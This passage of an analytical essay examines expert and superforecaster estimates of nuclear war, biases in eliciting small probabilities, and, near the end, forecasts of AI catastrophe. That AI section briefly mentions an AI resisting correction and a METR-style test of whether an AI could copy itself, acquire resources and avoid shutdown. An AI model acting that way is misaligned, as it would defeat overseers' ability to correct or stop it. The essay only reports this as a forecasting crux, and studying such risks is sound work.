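The participants' estimates of the probability of all-out war typically spanned many orders of magnitude, and in one of the Chinese crises they spanned twenty. If that crisis happened once a second, the highest estimate would imply an all-out war after eleven seconds on average, and the lowest after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

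Multiplication alone doesn't produce a gap that large. On a ladder without jumps, the highest estimate corresponds to about 62% per step and the lowest to about 1 in 15,000, so these two people differed by a factor of roughly 10,000 on a typical step. The organisers don't take the smallest figures literally. They see no real difference between 1 in 10 billion and something 100,000 times smaller, because a person who gives either figure thinks the event can be ignored. But they do think 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion express different beliefs.

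History doesn't rule out even the highest estimate, because if ten past crises had each carried that much risk, the chance of avoiding an all-out war in all of them would still have been better than one in three.

The organisers had hoped to learn whether a crisis over Korea is more dangerous than one with China or Russia, and whether a succession struggle is more dangerous than a dispute between states. The answers varied so widely that none of these comparisons came close to statistical significance.

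### Confident about different paths

A crisis can reach a strike on an American state by sixteen paths, because it can pass through or skip each of the four thresholds in between. In discussion, most participants stressed how hard it is to predict the course of a crisis. But the probabilities they wrote down implied that all-out war, if it came, had on average a 70% to 75% chance of following the path they thought most likely. If all sixteen paths were equally likely, each would have a chance of about 6%.

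Participants disagreed about the path of escalation, and for each crisis they had between five and eight different favourites. In one Korean crisis, one person was almost certain that an all-out war would begin with a direct jump from the first 25 deaths to a strike on the United States, while another was certain that it would climb through every threshold in turn. If five favourites were equally popular, at most a fifth of the participants could have picked the right one, far fewer than their confidence implied.

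The design could have produced some of this confidence. Participants had to estimate the five single steps but not the jumps, and anyone who left out every jump automatically gave the full ladder a probability of 100%. The organisers checked this and found that, among people who estimated at least one jump, those who estimated more jumps were no less confident in their favourite path.

Overconfidence is common among people who work on national security. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners judged whether statements about world affairs were true. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time, and those they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. These were quick survey answers, and an earlier study found that Canadian intelligence analysts, who had more time, made underconfident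 forecasts. The workshops were more like the survey, since participants had one day for four crises.

### What would happen after first use

In about two-thirds of the answers, a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use in the region, less likely to stop after American use, and least likely to reach an American state. The organisers call people who hold this view optimists. Someone who gives each of the last two steps a 45% chance of following the one before counts as an optimist, but thinks that one nuclear war in five would end with a strike on the United States.

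The definition of nuclear use also makes the optimism less surprising. The organisers counted any detonation outside a state's own territory, including a test over a remote sea, because they found it too hard to distinguish clearly between a test, a demonstration and an attack. Participants thought a test or demonstration was the most likely way for a crisis to become nuclear, and generally doubted that Washington would respond to one with a nuclear weapon. Many of the wars they expected to stop at threshold 3 may therefore have involved a single explosion that killed nobody. This may be why they sound more hopeful than the specialists in the 2024 survey, most of whom thought deliberate use was highly likely to lead to an exchange.

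Participants also disagreed about whether the original quarrel would still matter after the first detonation. Of the 39 sets of answers (one person attended two workshops and another all three), 18 showed the same belief about containment in all four crises. One participant in the Korean workshop expected the four crises to begin very differently but escalate identically after nuclear use, as if the danger to national survival would make everyone forget the original quarrel. Another expected three of the crises to develop almost identically before nuclear use and differently afterwards.

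### Why expertise made no difference

The workshops found no relationship between a person's field and their estimates. In the 2024 survey, the specialists' median was five times that of the superforecasters.

The small size of the workshops could alone explain why they found no clear difference between specialists and forecasters. Suppose that ten of the 39 sets of answers came from forecasters and that a typical answer differed from the average by a factor of 100. The standard error of the difference between the two groups would then be a factor of about five, so a real fivefold gap would look like chance. In the 2024 survey, which had 151 participants and a narrower range of answers, the same gap was about four times the standard error. The workshops are therefore weak evidence that specialists and forecasters agree about escalation.

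Workshop participants may also have disagreed less because the crises were invented, so nobody had to estimate how likely a crisis was to begin. But this can't be the main reason, since the gap in the 2024 survey stayed about as wide when participants assumed Russia and the United States were already fighting.

Another difference is that the workshop questions had no deadline. The organisers told participants to consider the whole duration of a crisis, which nuclear specialists found natural and forecasters found strange. Some nuclear specialists said a one-year limit would hardly change their answers, because they expected a conflict to develop quickly. Forecasters mostly expected events to move more slowly and said they would have given lower probabilities with such a limit. Adding a deadline, which nearly all forecasting questions have, could therefore create a gap between the groups.

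This would be easy to test by giving the same crises to two larger groups, one with a deadline and one without. The organisers regret using a different pair of countries in each workshop, because it prevented them from comparing the results directly.

### The case against giving a number

Such wide disagreement supports an old objection that some events don't have a probability anyone can know. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, as with dice or house fires, from uncertainty, where they can't. In 1937, John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war as an example of uncertainty and concluded, "We simply do not know."

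Acton himself used to apply this objection to nuclear war. In March 2022 he publicly doubted that anyone could estimate the likelihood of nuclear use. He later compared the task to forecasting modern American presidential elections using only the results from before 1804, when the electoral system changed. The one war in which nuclear weapons were used is a poor guide, since Japan did not know they existed and so could not have given in to a threat to use them.

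Scouras has doubts because the estimates "span the spectrum from zero to certainty". In Lugar's survey, the most common answer for the probability of a nuclear attack within ten years was 1% to 9%, which only 18 of the 79 respondents chose. Scouras argues that the true probability can lie in only one range, so most of the specialists must have been wrong. Calculated estimates also differ widely. Matthew Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism gave 29% over a decade, while the political scientist John Mueller calculated less than one in a million per attempt.

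The argument about Lugar's survey depends on there being a single true probability. Many statisticians think a probability describes what a person knows, so two people with different information can give different answers without either being wrong. This view defends the respondents against Scouras's charge, but it weakens the case for relying on their numbers, because 20% then describes what a respondent believes rather than a property of the world.

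Hellman had proposed that leading scientific bodies estimate how often deterrence will fail, and according to Johns Hopkins APL his proposal led Congress to order a study. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), reviewed the methods but made no estimate of its own. Its committee concluded that there is little direct evidence about the probability of nuclear war and that expert judgement is often the only source available. The committee found the policy relevance of an overall estimate "unclear", given the uncertainty and decision-makers' different attitudes to risk. It was more positive about narrower questions, such as how likely a detector at a border crossing is to register a given level of radiation.

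### What words hide

Refusing to give a number doesn't remove the disagreement. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro, but they wrote to Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote that phrase thought readers would take it to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable, and the Bay of Pigs invasion failed.

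Words are even less informative for nuclear war. US intelligence guidelines use one category, "remote", for probabilities from 1% to 5%, and nearly all annual estimates of nuclear war fall in or below it. A specialist who put the annual probability at 2% and a forecaster who put it at 0.05% might both call nuclear war a remote possibility and never discover that their estimates differed by a factor of forty.

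The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947, is another way to avoid giving a probability. The time on the clock represents how close the world is to catastrophe, but Scouras points out that nobody has defined the scale, so ten minutes to midnight need not mean half the danger of five. The clock also misses short crises. According to the clock, the Cuban missile crisis happened while the danger was falling, and the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 came during the safest period.

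Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that vaguer language about nuclear weapons gives people who want to cause fear more power to do so. But numbers can also help them do this, as may have happened after the attack on the Kerch Bridge.

The best evidence that numbers contain real information comes from the tournaments that produced the superforecasters. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions to the levels of precision that words allow, then scored them again. Rounding to two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", made the average Brier score 31% worse, and rounding to three made it 12% worse. The superforecasters' forecasts were more precise, so rounding hurt them much more, and using two categories made their average score more than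 six times as bad.

However, most people's forecasts lose little accuracy when they are put into well-chosen words. Rounding to the seven categories of the US intelligence scale made the average score only 0.7% worse for all forecasters and 6% worse for superforecasters. The forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the question closed, and the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about eleven levels of probability. Friedman and colleagues therefore show that a good forecaster can tell 10% from 30%, but they provide no evidence about whether anyone can tell 0.05% a year from 0.25%.

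This favors ladders like the one in the workshops, because they replace one tiny probability with several of ordinary size, which people may be better at judging. But nobody has scored forecasts of nuclear escalation against outcomes, and a small error repeated at each step becomes large after five multiplications.

Expressing estimates in words doesn't prevent overconfidence either. Some of the officials in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* answered in phrases such as "almost certain" instead of percentages, and they showed the same bias. Two minutes of training reduced it significantly, but that kind of training is difficult to give to people whose forecasts nobody can score.

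### Comparing policies instead of levels of risk

The National Academies committee suggested that decision-makers may find relative risks more useful than absolute ones. An adviser who can't say whether the chance of war is 0.1% or 1% might still know that a hotline would reduce it by a fifth. The 2024 survey gives this some support, since specialists and superforecasters ranked the same two policies highest even though they estimated the danger differently.

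The Carnegie Endowment team took a similar approach, calculating how much the probability of all-out war would fall if the probability of a single step fell by 1%. For small changes, this depends on the share of all-out wars that pass through that step. Steps near the top of the ladder ranked highest in all three workshops, because most paths run through them. Reducing the chance that an adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert early in a crisis also ranked fairly high. Participants' figures implied a 40% to 45% chance that an alert, if it happened, would come before the next 100 deaths.

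But the ranking had little effect on the advice. In the later workshops, the organisers told participants which step mattered most according to the participants' own figures and asked for a practical way to make it less likely. Participants often struggled, especially with steps near the top, and the organisers suspect that most recommended what they would have recommended anyway.

Relative estimates can mislead too. In *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026), forecasters put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.3%. Their estimate was 3.4% if the United States deployed nuclear weapons in the region and 1.1% if it didn't, which implies about a 9% chance of deployment. These figures don't show that deployment would triple the risk, because the United States would be more likely to deploy the weapons when relations were already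 bad, and bad relations would raise the risk by themselves.

Scouras goes further, arguing that for many policies, including cuts to nuclear arsenals, nobody knows whether the overall effect is good or bad. Fewer weapons would make the worst war less destructive, but might also make leaders less afraid of starting one. If he is right, estimating only how a policy changes the risk, and not the absolute level of risk, doesn't avoid the uncertainty.

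### Odds that governments act on anyway

The war in Ukraine changed Acton's mind about forecasting. American officials were already limiting support for Ukraine out of fear of nuclear escalation, so they were relying on some estimate of its likelihood, even if nobody had written it down. In early 2025 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, partly explained the reluctance to supply long-range weapons by saying that even a rise in the possibility of Russian nuclear use "from 5 to 15 per cent" would be extremely serious.

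Every decision of this kind implies a limit on the probability. Suppose a government thinks nuclear use would be fifty times as bad as a successful offensive would be good. If it supports an offensive that is sure to succeed, it is acting as if the chance of nuclear use were below 2%. Officials who write the figure down can at least argue about it. According to Acton, during the Cuban missile crisis advisers who wanted air strikes treated the probability of nuclear escalation as zero, while those who opposed them treated the harm as infinite. Neither side could have persuaded the other without discussing how likely escalation was.

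Acton also argues that the absolute level of the probability matters. It would be reasonable to help Ukraine attack Crimea if the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons over it were 0.01%, and to hesitate if the chance were 10%. This argument is harder to apply because well-informed people in his own workshops differed by far more than that factor of 1,000. Officials can use forecasting to learn that their advisers disagree about a fact on which the decision depends, but not to learn which adviser is right.

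For this reason the Carnegie team advises forecasters to round nuclear probabilities to one significant figure, or perhaps to the nearest order of magnitude, and to publish the range of individual answers. It advises leaders to ask each adviser which path to nuclear war seems most likely, because two advisers who both say 5% may have different paths in mind.

A probability estimate also needs a clearly stated condition. Bunn ties the US agencies' 50% estimate of Russian nuclear use in 2022 to a threat to Crimea, while the journalist Bob Woodward ties it to the encirclement of Russian troops in Kherson. A president who heard the figure without the condition would have learned very little.

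Acton still doubts estimates that cover decades. Before the invasion of Ukraine, he thought the greatest danger in a war there would be direct NATO intervention, but a year into the fighting he thought it was a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea. He sees little value in estimating the chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia over the next fifty years when the most dangerous path is so hard to identify in advance. This criticism applies less to estimates from the historical record, which are based on counts of nuclear wars and do not depend on how they would start. It does apply to forecasts that work through a list of possible crises, because the crisis that matters may not be on the list.

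## Experiments on how the wording of a question changes the answer

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who write 1% often believe the same thing as people who write 0.01%, and in those cases comparing their estimates makes no sense. Alongside its tournament on threats to humanity, the institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. For extinction caused by AI, their median was 2%, again between the two groups.

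The institute then asked the same sample again, with different wording. It first showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction overall and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The overall estimate had dropped by a factor of 750,000, although none of the examples gave any information about extinction.

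In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director argues that most people have no feel for probabilities this small. Karger cites Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI but put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

The second answer is not obviously better than the first. The median of 1 in 15 million is close to the smallest of the examples above. When the institute removed the lowest examples and asked again, some people picked the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only "as unlikely as anything here". The figure is also very optimistic. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which suggests about a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction over 78 years from natural causes alone. Humans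 are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but the median implies a total risk a thousand times smaller, even with nuclear weapons included.

The Forecasting Research Institute had also changed the examples and the format at the same time. Commenters on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about which mattered more. One thought it was the format, because people hear odds in discussions of lotteries and percentages in discussions of elections, so 0.1% sounds low and 1 in 1,000 sounds high. Another thought it was the examples and suggested testing this by showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group odds for common events only.

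Examples can also raise an estimate and make it more accurate. Karger's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who also wrote the Rethink Priorities estimate, guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies from a bee or wasp sting. After hearing the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. But Karger admits that it is hard to go from lightning deaths, which happen every year, to nuclear war.

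### "Fifty-fifty" and "a real possibility"

Surveys that ask for probabilities tend to get far more answers of exactly 50% than of 40% or 60%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, traced many of these answers to the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to mean "I don't know". Bruine de Bruin and colleagues later found that the excess of 50% answers was larger when people had to come up with a number themselves than when they could see a scale running from 0% to 100%.

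People who answer 50% when they mean "I don't know" distort the mean only a little when the true probability is 40%, but a great deal when it is 1%. If ninety people answer 1% and ten answer 50%, the mean is 5.9%. Without the nine people in Lugar's survey who put the five-year risk of an attack at 50% or more, the mean would fall from 16.4% to about 12% at most, while the median would move only a few places down the sorted list of answers. Nobody can now tell which of the nine were estimating the risk and which meant that they didn't know. The same doubt applies to Kennedy's odds of war over Cuba, and to the 50% that US agencies gave for Russian nuclear use in 2022.

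Words express probability even less precisely. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that produced the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but learned that a reader at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

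Andrew and Michael Mauboussin repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2018, asking more than 1,700 people online what probability each of 23 words and phrases expressed. The 20% to 80% range for "a real possibility" comes from their survey and matches the range Kent had found. Williams and colleagues cite the survey as a reason to ask for numbers. Even the bottom of that range is four times the specialists' median for a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, so a specialist who believes the risk is 5% and calls it "a real possibility" will probably alarm listeners more than the number would.

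### Splitting an event into its parts

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the possible reasons a car wouldn't start into branches. Some people saw the full tree, and others saw one with several branches missing, so that the missing causes belonged under "all other problems". The second group should have moved all the probability of the missing branches into that category, but they moved only part of it. On average, people gave causes other than the battery, fuel system and engine a total probability of 22% when the tree grouped them together and 44% when it listed them separately. Mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience made the same mistake.

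Tversky and Koehler (1994) built a theory on such results, which they called support theory. In it, people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description A has a level of support s(A), the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A as against B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then the support people find for it, s(A), is at most s(A₁) + s(A₂). Naming the possibilities reminds people of evidence that they didn't think of when they read the general description. Suppose "nuclear war" has a support of 1 and "no nuclear war" has 99, which gives a probability of 1%. If "false alarm", "conventional war that escalates" and "deliberate attack" bring to mind support of 1, 1 and 0.5, the judged probability of nuclear war rises to 2.5/101.5, or about 2.5%, without any new facts.

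In an experiment by Tversky and Koehler (1994), Stanford students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58%. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. Experts also give higher totals when possibilities are listed separately. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a patient to experienced doctors and had each estimate the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

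*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) reports the one well-known experiment of this kind on a nuclear crisis. Specialists judged how likely the Cuban missile crisis had been to end more violently than it did. Those who considered the violent endings broken down into narrower kinds gave them a higher total probability than those who did not. These were judgements about the past, so they don't show how large the effect is in forecasts.

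The fifty people on the 2015 PS21 panel put the chances of five possible nuclear exchanges over twenty years at between 2% and 9% each. If the conflicts are independent, these estimates imply a 24% chance of at least one exchange, or about 1.4% a year, which is close to the highest published estimates. The fault-tree result suggests that the panel would have given a lower figure if asked a single question about a nuclear exchange between any of those countries.

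Splitting an event into successive steps lowers its estimated probability, as with the ladder in the Carnegie Endowment's workshops. In a comment on the institute's research plans, Vasco Grilo proposed using more steps for extinction. The tournament's questions had jumped from the death of a tenth of humanity to the death of more than 99.9999% of it, and Grilo expected that asking about the levels in between would lower the estimates a great deal. Even if he is right, the lower estimates wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. An analyst can raise an estimate by listing more routes to nuclear war, or lower it by listing more stages on each route.

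In part of their 2024 survey, Williams and colleagues kept the list of rivalries from inflating the total probability of a catastrophe. They asked for the total in one question, then had participants divide 100% among five rivalries and "other" as the cause. Naming the rivalries may still have drawn probability away from "other", which had to cover any war that nobody has thought of, just as it had to cover the missing car faults.

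### Whether specialists and superforecasters are affected

Nobody had repeated the odds experiment with specialists or superforecasters when Karger gave his interview. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on the tournament announcement, guessed that both groups would be less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had settled views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large, since the public's answers moved by six orders of magnitude. Even a tenfold shift would be twice the size of the gap between the specialists and superforecasters in 2024.

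Professional knowledge did not protect the mechanics or the doctors, and statistical training may not be enough either. Preston and Baratta (1948) sold chances of winning a prize to the highest bidder, and players overpaid for chances of 1% and 5%. Professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology overpaid, as students did. But the players knew the probabilities, so the experiment shows how people value small chances, not how they estimate them.

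The Forecasting Research Institute (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes a difficulty that any new method would face. People mostly treat very unlikely events as impossible, but when asked about one, they think about it and overestimate it, so the question itself changes the belief. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds with known answers. Stan Pinsent, a commenter, suspected that the errors run mostly one way, because someone who believes 0.000001% is much more likely to write 0.001% than someone who believes 0.001% is to write 0.000001%.

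A large experiment led by Pavel Atanasov compares different ways of asking about rare events whose true frequency is known. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking give more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not yet know whether that would hold up. Nobody can run the same check for nuclear war. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, name slow feedback on accuracy as a basic obstacle to forecasting such disasters.

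Other recent work is less directly relevant. Silverman and Barnea (2024), in *The prediction order effect*, ran six studies with 7,955 people and found that people pick improbable outcomes, such as a win for the underdog, more often later in a series of predictions, even when they are paid to be right. They seem to feel that something unlikely is bound to happen eventually. Each participant in the 2024 nuclear survey considered more than a dozen events, which could have had a similar effect, although Silverman and Barnea's participants chose outcomes rather than estimating probabilities. Sun and LeBoeuf (2025), in *Prediction That Conflicts With Judgment*, found that people don't always predict the outcome they consider most likely, because they also care whether it is likely in absolute terms. Asking specialists what will happen therefore doesn't replace asking them how probable it is.

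The answer scale matters too. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) list scales with more gradations as one way to improve forecasts of unique political events. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that an irrelevant number shifted the answers of a language model, GPT-4o mini, by 3.3 percentage points on a 100-point scale and 0.9 on a 13-point one, though with only four cases per condition.

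### Turning many answers into one

After people have answered, the researcher still has to choose how to summarize their answers. For example, five people might answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The table compares the median, the mean and the geometric mean of the odds for these answers, and again after changing one answer at a time.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
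| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 5% | 15% | 4.0% |
| Lowest becomes 0.001% | 5% | 15% | 1.7% |
| Highest becomes 90% | 5% | 23% | 6.1% |

As with Rodriguez's three estimates, the mean depends mostly on the highest answer, and here the person who gave it may only have meant "I don't know". The geometric mean is sensitive to the lowest answer, and a single zero makes it zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's answers, therefore discards zeros before combining the rest, but this removes the most optimistic people from the sample. The median is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, even if the people at one end know something the others don't.

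Williams and colleagues chose the median because it is simple, transparent and resistant to outliers. They add that in the institute's earlier work the median was never the highest or lowest of the methods they compared. The 2022 tournament's headline figures are also medians. Among other nuclear estimates, Tetlock and Rodriguez used means, PS21 used a midpoint between the mean and median, and Samotsvety used a geometric mean.

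The choice of average doesn't create the gap between specialists and superforecasters in the 2024 survey. Specialists' answers had a standard deviation of 18.4 percentage points and superforecasters' 5.3, so both groups included some very high answers, and using means instead of medians would raise both figures. Geometric means can only be guessed from the published data. Combining the odds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each group's answers gives about 4.6% for specialists and 0.6% for superforecasters, a ratio of nearly eight to one, compared with five to one for the medians.

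### How much of the nuclear gap this could explain

Differences in wording and in how answers are summarized could easily make estimates differ several-fold between studies that asked different people different questions. The mean ten-year estimate in Lugar's survey was 50% higher than the median, and the PS21 panel's estimates for five conflicts add up to six times its estimate for NATO and Russia alone. The odds experiment found far larger effects, but it asked members of the public about extinction, which is much further from anyone's experience than the use of a single weapon.

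Specialists and superforecasters in 2024 read the same question on the same scale, so wording can explain their disagreement only if the two groups use the scale differently, and there are signs that they do. The highest quarter of specialists' answers put the chance before 2030 at 10% or more for each of three events: a deliberate detonation, a launch on a false alarm and an accidental explosion. The same figure is odd for such different events, and some specialists may have written 10% to mean "unlikely". The specialists' median was 20 times the superforecasters' for an accidental explosion, 13 times for a launch on a false alarm, about three times for a conflict between Russia and the United States, and only 1.3 times for an invasion of Taiwan. The gap therefore tends to be widest where the probabilities are smallest, as it would be if specialists were reluctant to write very small numbers.

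About 28 of the 110 specialists answered 1% or less. If just 27 others also believed the probability was that low, but wrote a higher number because 1% felt extreme, the median of the specialists' actual beliefs would be 1%, the same as the superforecasters'.

One answer in the survey counts against this explanation. The specialists gave a median probability of 1%, and the superforecasters 5%, that any state other than Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by 2030. Specialists can therefore give small numbers, and they did so on the subject where Tetlock's panels had shown real skill. Their higher figures for accidents and false alarms may reflect what they know about warning systems and weapon safety, as well as how they use a percentage scale. A reasonable guess is that habits of answering account for part of the fivefold gap, perhaps a factor of two, but the survey can't separate them from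 beliefs.

No published experiment appears to have asked specialists and superforecasters for the probability of 10 million nuclear deaths in both percentages and odds, or with and without examples of rare events. Nor does any appear to have tested whether listing the ways a catastrophe could happen first would raise their estimates. If rewording the question made specialists' answers fall tenfold and left superforecasters' answers unchanged, specialists would give the lower estimates. If both groups' answers fell by the same factor, they would still differ by the same ratio, but both current medians would be in doubt.

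## The same split over catastrophes from advanced AI

The superforecasters who answered questions about nuclear weapons in the 2022 tournament also answered questions about advanced AI, with the same percentage scale and deadlines. AI experts replaced the nuclear specialists for the AI questions. If experts and superforecasters differed only because of how each group habitually answers such questions, the gap between them would be about equally wide for both dangers wherever the probabilities are similar. The gaps are about equal for extinction by 2100, but for smaller disasters the gap is much wider for AI than for nuclear weapons.

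### One group of forecasters, two dangers

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the AI results (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation). The table's last two columns show the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' median, first for AI and then for nuclear weapons.

| Outcome | Deadline | Superforecasters, AI | AI experts | Ratio, AI | Ratio, nuclear weapons |
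|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dead | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 2 |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 | 2 |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 | 2 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 20 |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 12 |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 7 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and specialists were furthest apart on AI. Their estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 differed by 2.6 percentage points for AI and 0.5 for nuclear weapons. But the ratio between the two groups' estimates was almost the same for both risks. The superforecasters thought extinction by AI about five times as likely as extinction by nuclear weapons, and the AI experts' estimate was also about five times the nuclear specialists'.

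For the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, by contrast, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely a cause as AI, at 4% against 2.13%, while the AI experts' 12% for AI was higher than the nuclear specialists' 8% for nuclear weapons. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its estimate for this smaller catastrophe gives the chance that a disaster on that scale would kill everyone. For AI, it is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, compared with 2% and 7% for nuclear war. The superforecasters and AI experts therefore roughly agree that an AI disaster of that size could easily kill everyone, but disagree about whether one would happen. On nuclear weapons, the superforecasters and specialists nearly agreed about the first detonation, and their estimates diverged as the death toll rose.

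### No record and no agreed route

Forecasters of nuclear war have an 81-year record to work from, although they can't use it to distinguish a risk of 0.05% a year from one of 1%. The same methods give no meaningful estimate for AI. Laplace's rule gives an annual risk of 1.4% if the count starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, and 17% if it starts in 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Neither a chess program from the 1950s nor a chatbot from 2022 could have killed a tenth of humanity, so the years without a catastrophe hardly count as trials.

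AI is also changing much faster than nuclear weapons technology. A missile officer from 1980 would recognise most of today's nuclear forces, so the past is some evidence about next year. AI systems change so much within a few years that good behaviour by one generation is weak evidence about the next. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. People who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 20% can both accept that, because they disagree about future systems.

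Forecasters also don't agree on a list of routes to an AI catastrophe. Nuclear modellers can name the steps from a false alarm to a launch and find data for some of them. The routes for AI include a system that pursues goals its developers didn't intend and resists correction, and people who use AI to design a pathogen, but no one has a frequency for any step. A scholarly review, *Extinction of the human species*, attributes "deep uncertainty" to the fact that extinction would require events that are historically very improbable or unprecedented.

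Some of the disagreement is about timing. The superforecasters' probability of extinction by AI rose more than fourfold, from 0.38% to above 1.5%, when they assumed that either artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks) or transformative AI (which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) would arrive by 2070. If their answers were consistent, they gave such AI at most a 25% chance of arriving by then, since 25% of 1.5% is already about 0.38%. The AI experts' 3% would presumably rise under the same assumption too, so a gap would remain.

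### What the sceptics and the concerned still disagreed about

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find out what else caused the gap. In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration with 22 participants, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The "concerned" group, all experts, gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. The institute picked these people because they disagreed, so the gap between them is far wider than the one in the tournament.

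The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute weighted a yes and a no by how likely people thought each was, and calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between the groups, about 20 percentage points, by about one point.

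Even a well-chosen question leaves 95% of the disagreement in place, much as a war between Russia and the United States would have left the nuclear specialists and superforecasters about as far apart as before. Both AI groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at most economically valuable work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and humanity is hard to kill, so they wanted strong evidence that AI would be an exception. The concerned group thought that building something more capable than people was dangerous by default, and that the burden of proof lay with anyone who expected it to go well. No event before 2030 is likely to settle which starting point is right.

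The groups came much closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and counted large falls in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of causing such severe effects, and the concerned gave it 40%. The sceptics may expect the danger to arrive more slowly or to fall short of extinction, and either belief would lead them to give a very low probability of extinction by 2100. The forecasters in the Carnegie Endowment's workshops also said that a deadline would lower their answers.

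Neither group moved much towards the other. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) presents the study as an exploration of the limits of this kind of debate. The four-month tournament had also ended with little convergence. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their view when there is little prospect of anyone proving them wrong. It also notes that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

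The second finding is a real error, though it is about other people's opinions. The first is less informative, because anyone who thinks the danger comes from systems much more capable than today's should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. The tournament's most and least worried participants agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-range indicators, which we would also expect if they had read the same evidence well and disagreed about theory.

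### Who was right about AI progress

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four questions were about AI benchmarks and contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had given to what happened.

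| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
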